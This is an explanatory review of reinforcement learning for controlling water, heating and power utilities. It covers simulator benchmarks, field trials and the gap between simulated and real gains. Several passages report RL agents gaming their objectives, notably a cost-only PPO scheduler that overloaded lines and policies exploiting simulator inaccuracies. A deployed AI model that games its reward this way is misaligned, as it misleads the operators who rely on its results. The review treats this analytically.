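# Reinforcement learning in water and energy utilities: what deployments have achieved and why simulated gains often fail to carry over

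## How utilities are controlled and what reinforcement learning would change

In reinforcement learning (RL), software learns which actions to take from a numerical score of their results. Water and energy utilities interest RL researchers because operators must decide around the clock which pumps, boilers, generators and power lines to run, and poor decisions waste electricity and fuel and wear out machinery. Most of the research has been done only in simulation. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, drew on one of the few trials on real equipment, a heating network at a research factory in Darmstadt, and noted that most earlier studies of such systems had tested their controllers only in simulation. For power grids, Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues (2022), several of whom worked for the Dutch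 and French grid operators, described RL in *Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations* as a research niche without substantial deployment at that date.

A new controller in a utility has to work alongside an old one, or replace it, and the old ones are often good.

### From the valve to the control room

The basic unit of industrial control is a loop. A sensor takes a reading, such as the level in a tank. A controller compares it with a target value, called the setpoint, and an actuator (a valve, a motor, a circuit breaker) acts to reduce the difference. Engineers often nest these loops, so that an outer loop calculates the setpoint for an inner loop, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency. Each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes. The inner loops usually run on programmable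 logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers close to the equipment. Many use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which computes a correction from the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change.

Supervisory control sits above the local loops, choosing setpoints and switching units on and off. A treatment works on a single site typically uses a distributed control system for this. Pipes and power lines spread over a region need supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), in which a control centre polls field devices at fixed intervals (NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples) and sends back new setpoints. Operators watch the results on screens, adjust setpoints themselves and step in when something breaks. Some hazardous processes also have a separate safety system, often unconnected to the ordinary controls, that brings the process to a safe state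 when a reading crosses a threshold.

Even a very small plant has all these layers. *A Cyber-Twin Based Honeypot for Gathering Threat Intelligence* (2025) describes a six-stage water treatment plant that produces five gallons a minute. It has 68 sensors and actuators, a PLC for each stage, and one SCADA workstation where engineers can change process parameters or load new code into the PLCs.

Much of a water plant's day follows a fixed schedule. In *GVFs in the Real World*, Janjua, Shah and colleagues (2023) worked with a drinking-water plant that takes its water from a river. Chemicals make the solids in the raw water clump together, and pumps then draw the water through a membrane filter. Several times a day, on a strict schedule, the plant reverses the flow to clean the filter (backwashing). A daily maintenance test starts at 4:30 a.m. Staff change the chemical dose at most about once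 a day. Operators make all the irregular changes, such as shutdowns.

Beyond the plant, the main task is to keep tanks full enough. In *The Pump Scheduling Problem*, Donâncio, Vercouter and Roclawski (2022) recorded three years of human operation at a network with four fixed-speed pumps and two elevated tanks. The operators fill the tanks before the daily peak in demand, then let the level drop through the day so that the water does not go stale. They keep at least 3 metres of water in reserve and generally use each pump at most once a day to limit wear. *Model-Based Control of Water Treatment with Pumped Water Storage* (2024) describes a cruder scheme in which the pumps run until the tanks are full, then stay off until they are empty, while a separate local loop maintains pressure in the distribution pipes. This is rule-based control, which follows fixed rules and thresholds written by engineers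 and is the usual way utilities are controlled today.

Power grids have less margin for error. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) lists three conditions that must hold everywhere and at all times. No line may carry more current than its thermal limit allows. Voltage must stay within about 10% of its nominal value. Generation must equal consumption. An imbalance moves the grid's frequency away from its nominal value, which is 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America, and a deviation of about 2 hertz would probably collapse the whole grid. *Reinforcement Learning for Selective Key Applications in Power Systems* (Chen, Qu and colleagues) describes how automatic controls maintain this balance on several timescales. Individual generators respond to the local frequency within seconds, a central controller corrects their setpoints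 within minutes, and a scheduling process reassigns output over tens of minutes to hours.

Control-room staff at a transmission system operator (TSO), the body that runs a high-voltage grid in real time, must keep the grid within its limits and ensure that it would stay there after the sudden loss of any single line, generator or other element. Kelly and colleagues rank the remedies for an overloaded line by cost. Switching lines in or out is cheap, as is splitting or joining the conductors inside a substation, and both send current along other paths. Ordering generators to change their output costs money, and cutting off customers is the last resort. Existing tools cannot simulate all the switching options in the time available, so staff tend to rely on experience.

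In a heating network, boilers and other units heat water, pumps circulate it, and tanks store some of the heat. The usual rules switch a unit on when the water falls below one temperature and off when it rises above a higher one. The gap between the two thresholds keeps the unit from switching on and off too often. PID loops handle the remaining control.

The established alternative to fixed rules is model predictive control (MPC). At each step, an MPC controller takes the latest measurements and forecasts, uses a model of the plant to search for the best plan for the coming hours or days, carries out only the first step of that plan, and then repeats the process. It can respect limits explicitly and take tomorrow's prices into account. Its weakness is that it depends on a model, which must first be fitted to the plant and can be large. In *Efficient Economic Model Predictive Control of Water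 Treatment Process* (2024), the standard simulation of a wastewater plant, with five reaction compartments and a settling tank, has 145 differential equations. Optimising over a model that size every few minutes takes a lot of computation.

RL does most of that computation in advance, during training. Training may take a very long time, but the finished policy, usually a neural network, can then compute an action from observations almost instantly. Researchers often call the approach "model-free" because many RL algorithms never build an explicit model of the plant. The term can mislead, since the training data very often come from a simulator, and someone still has to model the plant to build it.

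### A heating network as a learning problem

The Darmstadt network will serve as a running example. It has a gas boiler, two combined heat and power units (gas engines that produce electricity and heat together) and a storage tank that the controller can charge or discharge. A second, passive tank acts as a buffer between the heat-producing units and the consumers. The factory needs water at 70 °C for production, but 55 °C is enough when it only has to heat its building.

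To turn this into an RL problem, an engineer has to specify a state, a set of actions and a reward. Lademann and colleagues describe the Darmstadt team's choices.

The state is the information that the agent, the learning software that chooses the actions, receives at each step. Here it includes three temperatures from each tank, the heat demand, which units are on, how long the two engines have been running, the electricity use of the rest of the factory, and current energy prices, but no forecasts. The sensors do not measure everything that determines how the plant will behave, a limitation called partial observability. For example, three thermometers cannot show exactly how much heat a layered tank holds.

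Every three minutes, the agent chooses one of three options for each of four components. The boiler and the two engines can each be off, or on at either of two temperature setpoints, and the storage tank can charge, idle or discharge. This gives 81 possible combinations. An extra rule blocks any choice that would stop an engine before it has run for three hours.

The reward is the score the algorithm receives after each action. Here it is a negative number that combines the cost of electricity, gas and maintenance with penalties for missing target temperatures, switching units on, and stopping the engines too early. Unlike gas, a degree below target has no price, so its weight in the sum is a judgement about the factory's priorities. The Darmstadt team used the existing rule-based controller as a reference for setting such weights.

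The agent does not try to maximise the next reward alone. Its objective is the expected discounted return, which for a policy π is

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ], with t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and E is the average over everything uncertain, such as demand. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. Its effect depends on the length of a step. With one decision every three minutes, a day has 480 steps, so at γ = 0.99 a reward one day ahead counts for 0.99⁴⁸⁰, or less than 1%, of an immediate one. At γ = 0.999 it counts for about 62%. An agent trained with γ = 0.99 therefore has almost nothing to gain from preparing for tomorrow's electricity prices, however good its data.

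Much of the profit comes from preparation. Emptying the storage tank in the afternoon may earn little at the time, but it makes room for the engines' heat, so they can run for long periods in the evening if electricity is expensive then. The learning algorithm has to attribute the evening's profit to the afternoon's decision.

One family of algorithms does this by estimating, for every state s and action a, the return that should follow. This estimate is the Q-value. After each step Q-learning, the best-known method of the kind, makes the correction

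Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

where s′ is the state that actually followed, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is a small step size. If the result was better than expected, the estimate rises. Over many repetitions the value of a profitable evening spreads backwards, step by step, to the afternoon that made it possible. Another family adjusts the policy directly, making actions with good results more probable. The Darmstadt agent belongs to this family. Its algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, limits how far a single update can move the policy, which keeps training stable. It trained on simulated periods of a week, long enough to contain daily price cycles as well as the difference between weekdays and weekends.

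On the real network, the agent's commands overwrite the supervisory rules in the PLC, while the local loops that open valves and sequence pumps keep running. If the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank leaves its permitted range (45 to 85 °C during production), the PLC restores the rule-based controller until the reading is back within limits. In a trial like this one, the old controller provides this automatic fallback and also serves as the baseline against which the team judges the new controller.

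### Good problems, bad places to experiment

Delayed effects and storage also occur outside heating. In the plant that Janjua and colleagues studied, changing the chemical dose alters the pressure on the filter within 30 minutes, but too much chemical can degrade the filter over months, and no fixed threshold handles both effects well. Viebahn and colleagues point out that a grid operator's action now changes which actions will be available later.

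The number of possible grid layouts is another difficulty. Viebahn and colleagues took part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid and allowed changes at only seven substations. Reconfiguring one substation at a time gives about 200 possible layouts, two about 15,000, and three about 600,000. At one second per calculation, checking them all would take days. RL researchers hope that a trained policy can find good layouts quickly, including some that people would miss. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that the French TSO, RTE, launched a public RL competition in 2019 because the network may have cheap flexibility that operators currently overlook.

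Chen and colleagues acknowledge the fair objection that existing controllers mostly work "just fine". They answer that as grids add more wind and solar power, and more devices that nobody has modelled accurately, methods that depend on a good model will become harder to use. They also present RL as a complement to conventional controllers, for instance as a way to tune their parameters. This is a reasonable case for research but a weaker one for replacing a controller today, because an RL system would have to improve on something that engineers have been adjusting for years.

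A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error. It has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict (exploration) as well as repeat the ones that have worked (exploitation), and early in training its choices are close to random. A common method is to take a random action in a fixed share of steps. For the pumps in the data of Donâncio and colleagues, with one decision a minute and a 10% share, this would mean 144 random choices a day, in a system where people generally use each pump at most once a day. Donâncio and colleagues note that random exploration conflicts with the limit on switching and can take the tanks to levels that the safety rules forbid.

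The risks are even greater on a grid. A utility cannot take the network out of service to test it, and Kelly and colleagues rule out training on the physical grid altogether, which is why the competition came with a simulator. Learning from a real plant is also slow. In a year of operation, the Darmstadt agent makes about 175,000 decisions, but an agent at a river-fed waterworks sees only one spring thaw, when snowmelt makes the incoming water cloudy.

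So almost everyone first trains the agent on a substitute for the plant, usually a simulator. Where no simulator exists, as at the plant Janjua and colleagues worked with, the substitute is a record of past operation. Learning a policy from such a record, without trying new actions on the plant, is called offline RL.

### The simulation-to-reality gap

Terms for the differences between simulation and reality vary in scope. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) uses "simulation-to-reality gap" for any discrepancy between a simulated thing and its real counterpart. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) makes a finer distinction. It uses "reality gap" for differences between the two environments, such as inaccurately simulated friction, and "performance gap" for the absolute difference between a single policy's scores in simulation and in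 reality.

A utility needs another number, because it already has a working controller. What it wants to know is how much better the new one would be. Let J be any performance score for which higher is better. Then, in a given setting,

gain = J(RL) − J(baseline)

and the simulation-to-reality gap, as the term applies from here on, is

gap = gain in simulation − gain in the field.

Suppose J is the daily running cost in euros with a minus sign in front. The figures below are invented.

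| Setting | Baseline | RL | Gain from RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −1,000 | −900 | +100 |
| Field | −850 | −880 | −30 |

The RL controller cost 900 euros a day in simulation and 880 on the real plant. Judged alone, it transferred very well, with a performance gap in the robotics sense of only 20 euros. But switching to it saved 100 euros a day in simulation, and on the real plant the utility would lose 30 euros a day by switching. The simulation-to-reality gap is therefore 100 − (−30) = 130 euros a day.

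The 130-euro gap arises because the simulation underrated the existing controller by 150 euros and the RL controller by only 20. Even a crude simulator can predict the gain correctly if it is wrong by the same amount for both controllers, because the errors cancel out. If it is wrong for only one, the predicted gain will be wrong however closely the simulator matches the other. Such errors are more likely to benefit the RL controller, since it trained in the simulator and, as Aljalbout and colleagues warn, policies can reach high scores by exploiting a simulator's inaccuracies.

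This reversal happened at Darmstadt, where the agent had lower running costs than the rules in simulation but slightly higher ones on the real network. A controller that saves 12% in simulation and 5% in the field has a gap of 7 percentage points, but may still be worth installing. Calculating the gap takes four measurements: the performance of the agent and of the baseline, each in simulation and in the field. These must be in comparable units, such as cost per kilowatt-hour, because totals from a simulated season and a field trial of a few days are not comparable.

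### Five stages of use

Lademann, Clement and colleagues observe in *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies* that researchers often compare RL and MPC in simulation without transferring either to a real plant. A claim that RL "has been applied" to a utility can therefore refer to any of five stages, from an experiment on a laptop to a controller that runs unattended.

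1. Simulator only. The agent trains and runs in a model of the plant. Researchers can repeat each scenario exactly with another controller, but the results are only as good as the model.
2. Recorded data. The software learns from, or faces a test on, logs of a real plant. The measurements are real, but the log holds only the consequences of what the old controller or the operators did.
3. Live data, with outputs only logged or shown. The software receives current readings and produces commands, but none of them reaches the equipment automatically. If operators see the output and decide whether to carry it out, the system is in advisory mode.
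4. Closed loop for a limited trial. Commands reach the equipment without a person approving each one, for hours, days or months, usually with a fallback. This is the first stage at which the plant's response shows directly what the agent's own decisions do.
5. Routine closed-loop operation. The utility relies on the controller as part of normal business, through seasons, maintenance and changes of staff.

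"Closed loop" has a narrower meaning here than in control engineering, where it covers any controller that reacts to measurements, a thermostat included.

A project does not have to pass through the stages in order or aim for the last one. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks* (2023) proposes giving operators recommended setpoints and phasing them into daily operations, partly to catch errors left over from the simulation. Viebahn and colleagues describe tools for grid control rooms that suggest actions while the operator decides which are acceptable. Such a tool can be in daily use for years and still be at stage 3. Its results are harder to credit to the software because they also depend on which suggestions the operators accepted.

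## What studies in simulators and benchmarks have shown

Nearly all the gains that researchers report for RL in utilities come from simulation alone, the first of the five stages. Power grids have public competitions and shared benchmarks, so results there are the easiest to compare. In water and heating, a team more often models a single network and reports the saving for that network.

### Running a simulated grid

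RTE ran several editions of its competition, Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), between 2019 and 2023. It released Grid2Op, an open-source simulator, for the competition. The simulator advances in five-minute steps, according to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, the agent receives the state of the grid and picks an action, and Grid2Op calculates the resulting power flows. The agent can change the grid's layout or order generators to change their output (redispatch).

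The simulator's rules imitate some of the limits a control room faces. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) describes the main ones. Generators can change their output only so fast, and the agent must wait before reconnecting a disconnected line. If a line stays overloaded for more than two steps, the simulator trips it, and its power shifts to other lines, which may overload in turn. Harder versions also cut lines without warning, to imitate bad weather. A run ends early if the grid fails to meet demand or breaks into separate pieces. The usual score is the survival rate, the share of the scenario's steps completed before the run ends. Teams also compare the cost of redispatch.

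Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) note in *Learning to Run Power Networks* that entries that used rule-based expert systems or brute-force search instead of RL took several top-three places. The 2019 winner combined a form of Q-learning with a threshold, so that the agent acted only when a line came close to its limit. Every later solution kept some version of that threshold.

Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, describe the 2022 winner, which they built at the Vienna company enliteAI for a simulated grid with 118 substations and 186 lines. In most steps no line is overloaded, and fixed rules either do nothing or move the grid back towards its normal layout and schedule. When a line is overloaded, a conventional optimiser calculates a redispatch, and a neural network trained by RL proposes a change of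 layout. The program tries both in a short simulation and carries out whichever takes more load off the fullest line. If neither is enough, it adds an optimised redispatch to each of the neural network's five best layouts and chooses one of these combinations.

The network learned through a modified version of AlphaZero, a method first developed for board games. During training, the program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree by simulating sequences of actions and runs more simulations on branches that have gone well so far. The network then trains on the search results, and the improved network guides the next search.

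With the learned component added to the redispatch optimiser, the grid survived 82% of the time, against 75% with the optimiser alone, and redispatch cost 60% less. The optimiser alone is a good baseline because the comparison isolates what the learned component adds to a competent conventional tool. Fuxjäger and colleagues still expected smaller savings on a real grid, partly because operators would limit switching by skipping layout changes that bring little benefit.

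The system was also tested as a planning tool on 246 simulated days with congestion. A setting controls how much priority it gives switching over redispatch. With this setting at its midpoint, plans used about a fifth as much redispatch as redispatch-only plans and left slightly less congestion. Switching alone left about 5% of the original congestion, compared with under 1% for the other plans.

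In another test, the team drew up switching plans for one wind forecast, then tried them with different wind output. They raised or lowered all wind output by 10%, or raised it by 25% on one side of the grid, east or west, and lowered it by 25% on the other. The planned switching still reduced congestion in more than three quarters of cases. But in a small share it caused far worse overloads than doing nothing would have, and those cases matter more than the average to an operator whose first duty is to avoid a blackout.

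### Standard algorithms without the engineering

The 2022 winner added many hand-built components to its learning algorithm. Marchesini and colleagues, who include staff of the French, British and German grid operators, measured how common algorithms perform with far fewer such components. Their benchmark, RL2Grid, has 39 tasks on simulated grids with 14, 36 or 118 substations, and each scenario lasts a month.

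As on the Dutch grid, there are too many possible layouts to try them all. A substation with four lines, two generators and one load allows 55 switching actions, and one substation in the larger grids can have more than 65,000 configurations. For the easiest level of each task, the team therefore shortlisted actions in advance (50 on the smallest grid) by how long the grid kept running under each one.

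The table gives survival rates at that level for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used at Darmstadt. The "idle rule" stops the agent from acting while every line is below 95% of its limit. The "recovery rule" also returns the grid to its original layout, one substation at a time, once the loads are safe again.

| Simulated grid | PPO alone | With idle rule | With recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|
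| 14 substations | 74% | 99% | 97% |
| 36 substations, random line failures | 6% | 17% | 29% |
| 118 substations, planned maintenance only | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| 118 substations, random failures, batteries | 4% | 18% | 28% |

On the smallest grid, the idle rule raised DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, from 7% to 86%. This rule, which reflects operators' common sense, made more difference there than the choice of algorithm. On the larger grids, no algorithm with either rule got past 29%, and agents that could only redispatch never got past 25%. Each run was limited to 48 hours of computing, so longer training might have helped, but these figures are averages over the final training episodes, not scores on separate test scenarios.

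A later version of PPO, meant to keep overloads and lost load within explicit limits, failed even on the 14-substation grid and overloaded lines more severely than the unconstrained version.

That small grid is otherwise nearly solved. In scenarios of 8,064 steps, or four weeks, Zetto and colleagues found that an agent that never acted survived 10.5% of the time, while DQN did worse, at 1.1%. A carefully tuned PPO with added rules reached 91.8%, and an AlphaZero-type agent reached 92.8%. Replacing the latter's reward with a simple signal for whether the grid had survived raised its score to 98.4%, while a reward that combined several aims reached only 56%. The best figures are averages of each run's peak during training, so they slightly overstate performance.

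Zetto and colleagues conclude that a reliable system needs engineers' rules as well as RL. They chose a network of 14 substations as a manageable test case, whereas real transmission networks have thousands of nodes.

### Cheaper schedules that overload the lines

*PowerZooJax* (2026) is a benchmark that covers more of the power system. Its five tasks include generator scheduling, control of flexible loads on a local network, and a data centre with its own power supply. Pan, Liu and colleagues rewrote the grid calculations to run on the same graphics processor as the learning algorithm. Training was 8 to 780 times faster than with conventional simulators, depending on the task and on how much solving each step required.

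Speed makes it practical to repeat an experiment under many conditions, and a result from the transmission task shows why that matters. In this task, an agent decides every half hour which of 54 generators to run and at what output. The first baseline switches on generators from the cheapest upwards until they cover demand plus a 5% reserve, ignoring the limits of the lines. The second keeps every generator on.

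| Controller | Cost per day | Evaluations with overloaded lines | With too little reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, rewarded for low cost only | £1.58 million | 36% | 7% |
| Cheapest generators first | £2.89 million | | |
| PPO with penalties for violations | £3.50 million | 6% | 0% |
| All generators on | £4.34 million | | |

PPO beat the cheapest-first rule by 45% on cost, but partly by running the grid in ways that no operator would accept. The safer version, which adjusts a separate penalty for each kind of violation as it trains, removed most of the overloads, but its costs were 21% higher than the cheapest-first rule's. When Pan and colleagues cut line capacity to 85%, the safer version still overloaded lines in 16% of evaluations, compared with 49% for the cost-only version.

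Neither baseline optimises the schedule over the day, so the figures do not show whether RL would improve on a well-run scheduling process. The task also uses a simplified, linear calculation of power flows that leaves out voltage, so a schedule with unacceptable voltages would go unnoticed.

### Voltage control with wrong grid data: ISO New England

The agents discussed so far all trained on a correct description of the grid they would face, but real grid models contain errors. ISO New England, which runs the high-voltage grid in six north-eastern US states, wanted to know how much these errors matter. Shi, Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked for the company, tested this in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (2024).

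The agent must bring every bus (a node of the grid) back to between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal voltage, mainly by changing the voltage setpoints of generators. It earns a positive reward when all buses are in range and a negative one otherwise. The penalty is much larger if any voltage falls below 0.8 or rises above 1.2 times nominal, or if the calculation finds no stable solution. An episode ends when the voltages are back in range or the agent runs out of attempts. The agent's score is its average reward per attempt, so it scores higher when it corrects the voltages in fewer attempts.

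The first experiment concerned impedance, a line's opposition to alternating current. Impedance determines how far the voltage drops along a line and how power divides between parallel routes. The team trained agents under four conditions:

- on the correct grid model
- with the impedance of one line wrong by 8%
- with the impedance of one line wrong by 20%
- with random errors of between −20% and +20% on every line

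All the agents were then tested on the correct model. The experiments covered two public test networks, one with 14 buses and a synthetic one with 200, and used 10,000 training episodes, 5,000 test episodes and five random seeds.

The model errors did little harm. On the 200-bus network, agents using DDPG, an algorithm for continuous control settings, came close to the best possible score whichever model they had trained on, and typically restored the voltages in a single attempt. When the reward also accounted for electrical losses, agents trained with wrong impedances could be less efficient, but they still corrected the voltages.

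The second experiment covered outages and used a different algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC). On the 200-bus network, the team disconnected the ten most heavily loaded lines at random, over 20,000 training and 10,000 test scenarios. They then used ISO New England's own production-grade model, which represents individual circuit breakers and has about 21,000 buses. Merging buses separated only by breakers reduced it to about 1,200 buses and 3,400 branches. The agent trained on 20 selected outages of one or two elements. It was then tested on ten new ones, over 5,000 scenarios, and cleared every voltage violation in one attempt.

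In some of the earlier outage tests, losing the line corrected the voltages before the agent acted, so those cases did not test the agent.

The last experiment aimed to reduce wear on transformers that adjust voltage by moving a mechanical tap. Operators prefer to move as few of these taps as possible. When tap movements did not affect its reward, the agent moved the taps on all 17 transformers in 2,605 of 10,000 test cases. Adding a small reward for each tap left in place reduced the number of movements.

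Every voltage in the study came from a power-flow calculation, although the title refers to "Real-World Power Systems" and the largest model describes a real grid. In the impedance experiment, the "real world" was the same calculation with the correct impedance values restored. That experiment did not use the production-grade model. On the production-grade model, the agent was trained and tested with the same line data, and only the outages changed. The loads and generator outputs were statistical samples. The tests used no live control-room readings, unlike those in Jiangsu, China, where a grid operator installed RL software.

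A power-flow calculation also gives only the state in which the grid settles and leaves out how long equipment takes to respond. Since the agent usually finished in one attempt, the task hardly tested planning over time, which is the main reason for using RL.

The study also doesn't compare the agents with ISO New England's existing voltage control, so it measures no gain over a baseline. Shi and colleagues write that their results prove the agents suitable for real grids, which goes too far. The results support the narrower but useful conclusion that moderate errors in line data are probably not the main obstacle for this task.

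### Water: pumps, dams and membranes

The pump-scheduling testbed of Donâncio and colleagues comes closer to a real utility because it is built on three years of minute-by-minute records of human operation. The simulator replays the recorded water consumption. Every minute, the agent chooses one of the four pumps or none, and the simulator calculates the flow, the electricity use and the new tank level. The tank level at midnight carries over, so an agent that empties the tank by the end of one day starts the next with it empty.

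The reward has to balance conflicting aims. The pumps must lift water 47 metres when the two tanks are empty and 57 metres when they are full, so pumping a litre into a full tank takes about a fifth more energy than pumping it into an empty one. An agent rewarded only for saving electricity would tend to keep the tanks low, so the reward includes a penalty when the level drops into the operators' 3-metre reserve. It also includes a bonus for letting the level fall below 6 metres once a day, to keep the water fresh, and discourages frequent switching.

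The researchers chose the reward weights themselves and do not claim that their reward leads to the best policy, so a higher score than the operators' would not prove better operation. However, the testbed can be used to compare electricity use, tank levels and switching separately with the operators' actual results, which few simulated studies allow.

*Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues, 2025) provides two further water tasks. In one, an agent decides each day how much water to release from a dam. In year-long test runs, PPO met demand better than four simple rules and caused far fewer overflows. But the rules were weak baselines. One picked a release at random, two each released a fixed amount, and the fourth followed a moving average of past demand. The benchmark includes decisions by human experts for agents to imitate, but the comparison left them out.

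The other task is to choose which pumps run in a town's distribution network, simulated with EPANET, a standard hydraulic program from the US Environmental Protection Agency. The baselines here include a realistic one, the rules supplied with the network model, which switch pumps according to tank levels. DQN scored higher than these rules, and its results varied little over 20 test runs. The score measures only how much of the demand the network meets and how well it avoids overflowing tanks, so a higher score does not imply a lower electricity bill.

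EPANET is also slow for this purpose. One episode took 73 seconds, compared with less than a tenth of a second for the dam. Running 10,000 EPANET episodes one after another would take more than eight days.

In desalination by reverse osmosis, pumps force water through membranes that hold back the salt. The membranes gradually clog, and production has to stop each time they are cleaned. Novo, in *When the plant learns to run itself*, reports that Shim and colleagues (2025) used RL to time the cleaning in a simulated industrial plant that makes ultrapure water with the same kind of membrane. Operating costs fell by 16% and operating time rose by 140%. A plant can more than double its operating time only if it was idle a lot before, so the size of this gain depends heavily on the baseline cleaning schedule.

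None of the RL studies that Novo reviews had controlled a physical desalination plant. The closest was a Korean study that fitted its simulator to operating data from an industrial plant, but it also ran its agents only in simulation.

### Heating: two days in Espoo, two weeks in Osimo

*Deep reinforcement learning for fuel cost optimization in district heating* (Deng, Eklund and colleagues, 2023) uses a detailed physical simulation of the district heating network in Espoo, Finland, which has more than 800 kilometres of pipes. Every hour the agent receives 271 values and sets the temperature of the water leaving the plants and the amount of heat to put into or take out of a storage tank. An added module limits sudden temperature changes, which could damage the plants, and ends the episode if the agent keeps trying to draw more heat than the tank holds.

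The team compared three RL algorithms with the operators' manual plan and with an evolutionary search, which improves a plan by repeatedly varying it and keeping the better versions. The actual costs are confidential, so the figures are on an arbitrary scale.

| Method | Fuel cost over two days | Compared with manual plan |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 35.26 | −5.4% |
| TD3 | 35.97 | −3.5% |
| Evolutionary search | 36.47 | −2.2% |
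| Manual plan | 37.29 | |
| PPO | 37.42 | +0.3% |

A saving of 5.4% over experienced operators would be worth having on a system that supplies more than 800 megawatts on cold days, but the experiment gives little reason to expect it beyond the two days tested. All 30 training episodes of each algorithm used the same two days in November 2022, with the same starting condition, weather, demand and fuel prices, and there was no separate test period. SAC produced seven plans that the plant could have carried out, and 35.26 is the cost of the cheapest.

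In effect, the algorithms searched for a good plan for two days whose weather and prices were already on record, whereas operators have to plan from forecasts. The algorithms' results also differed by as much as the saving. If the team had tried only PPO, they would have concluded that RL was slightly worse than manual operation.

*Advanced control techniques for CHP-DH systems* (Mugnini, Ferracuti and colleagues, 2022) compared RL with MPC on a smaller network in Osimo, Italy, where an engine and gas boilers heat about 1,280 customers. Both controllers chose the temperature and flow of the water. Over two weeks in January, MPC used 5.9% less gas than the plant had, and RL used 3.2% less. Over two milder weeks in spring, MPC saved 4.8% and RL saved 2.4%.

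The study's own energy figures cast doubt on MPC's apparent clear win. The heat a plant supplies either reaches customers or escapes into the ground around the pipes. If customers receive as much heat as before, a controller can save energy only by reducing those losses.

| January test, megawatt-hours | Heat supplied | Lost from pipes |
|---|---|---|
| Real plant | 1,413 | 187.9 |
| MPC, simulated | 1,297 | 180.6 |
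| RL, simulated | 1,351 | 175.6 |

With MPC, the heat supply fell by 116 megawatt-hours, but losses fell by only 7. With RL, supply fell by 62 and losses by 12. The water in the pipes cannot store nearly enough heat to explain the difference, so most of the apparent saving must have another source.

The most likely explanation for the discrepancy is the way the comparison was made. Mugnini and colleagues ran both new controllers in a simplified model and compared the results with measurements from the real plant, so any mismatch between model and plant counts as a saving or a loss. The model also contains a correction term, added to keep the temperature of the returning water realistic. This term adds or removes 1,500 kilowatts for every degree of deviation from the target, so an average deviation of about 0.2 °C could account for the whole discrepancy under MPC. Running the existing control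 rules in the same model would have avoided the problem. On pipe losses alone, the ranking is reversed, as RL reduced them by 6.5% and MPC by 3.9%.

Mugnini and colleagues call the MPC savings potential rather than actual, and treat the loss estimates as qualitative. Their account of the work involved may be more useful to a utility than the percentages. The hard part was building the model for MPC and training the agent for RL. The team ran many trials to find suitable reward weights, and could not be sure that better ones did not exist. RL also needed the modelling work, since the agent trained on the same model.

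### What the simulators leave out

Almost all these studies tested the agent in the same simulator in which it had trained. Testing with new weather and demand can show whether the agent copes with unfamiliar days, but not whether the simulator is accurate. If the simulator underestimates how fast a membrane clogs, training and testing contain the same error, and the results don't reveal it. Of these studies, only the impedance experiment deliberately trained agents on incorrect physics and tested them on correct physics. Fitting a simulator to plant data can reduce such errors, but finding those that remain requires a trial on the plant.

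Training on many altered versions of the simulator (domain randomisation) is a common precaution in robotics. According to Novo, no RL study in desalination had yet tried it.

Most simulators also unrealistically provide the agent with exact readings at every step and carry out its commands as given. In Osimo, the measured temperature of the returning water fluctuated rapidly in ways the model could not reproduce. Mugnini and colleagues suspected delays in the controls, measurement errors or slow mechanical parts. A controller that reacts to each reading may behave quite differently when some readings are noisy, and a test without noise cannot show this.

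Some of the simplifications on the grid side favour the agent. Marchesini and colleagues point out that real operators, unlike agents in Grid2Op, cannot connect every element of a substation to every busbar. The simulator also simulates only some failures, chosen at random, while operators have to guard against the loss of any single component. Other simplifications may make the task harder than it is in reality. Grid2Op disconnects a line after a short overload, while a control room would do almost anything to prevent the line from overheating.

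These simulations also leave out the operators, who can reject a command, take a pump out of service for repair or step in when demand is unusual. At the waterworks that Donâncio and colleagues studied, staff normally run one pump at a time but can run several when demand is exceptionally high. The agent can run at most one, so on those days it has fewer options than the staff it is supposed to match.

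## Learning from recorded plant data instead of a simulator

Some plants have no simulator accurate enough to train a controller, and building one can cost more than the controller would save. But they usually have years of stored sensor readings. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025), which deals with chemical plants, recommends training on such records because a simulator misses much of how a real process behaves.

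For RL, an engineer divides the log into short steps. Each step contains the plant's state, the action that the operators or the old controller took, the next state, and a reward that the engineer calculates from the readings. The log covers only actions that someone took, which is a serious limitation when looking for a better way to run the plant, though a minor one when predicting how it will behave under its present operators.

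### Predicting a drinking-water plant

Janjua and colleagues had no accurate simulator of their Canadian plant and no money to commission one. The plant records 480 values every second, or more than 31 million sets of readings a year. The values include the water's temperature, acidity, cloudiness (turbidity) and organic carbon, as well as pressures, flows, pump speeds and valve positions. The team dropped the values that never changed, which left 185.

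These data vary with the season. In winter, clean water flows under the river ice into the intake. The spring thaw brings cloudy water with more organic matter, and heavy rain and mountain snowmelt do the same in early summer. The operating mode also affects the readings. When the plant reverses the flow to clean its filter, some readings move into ranges that would be abnormal during production. Sensors also get dirty over the weeks, and their readings jump when staff clean them.

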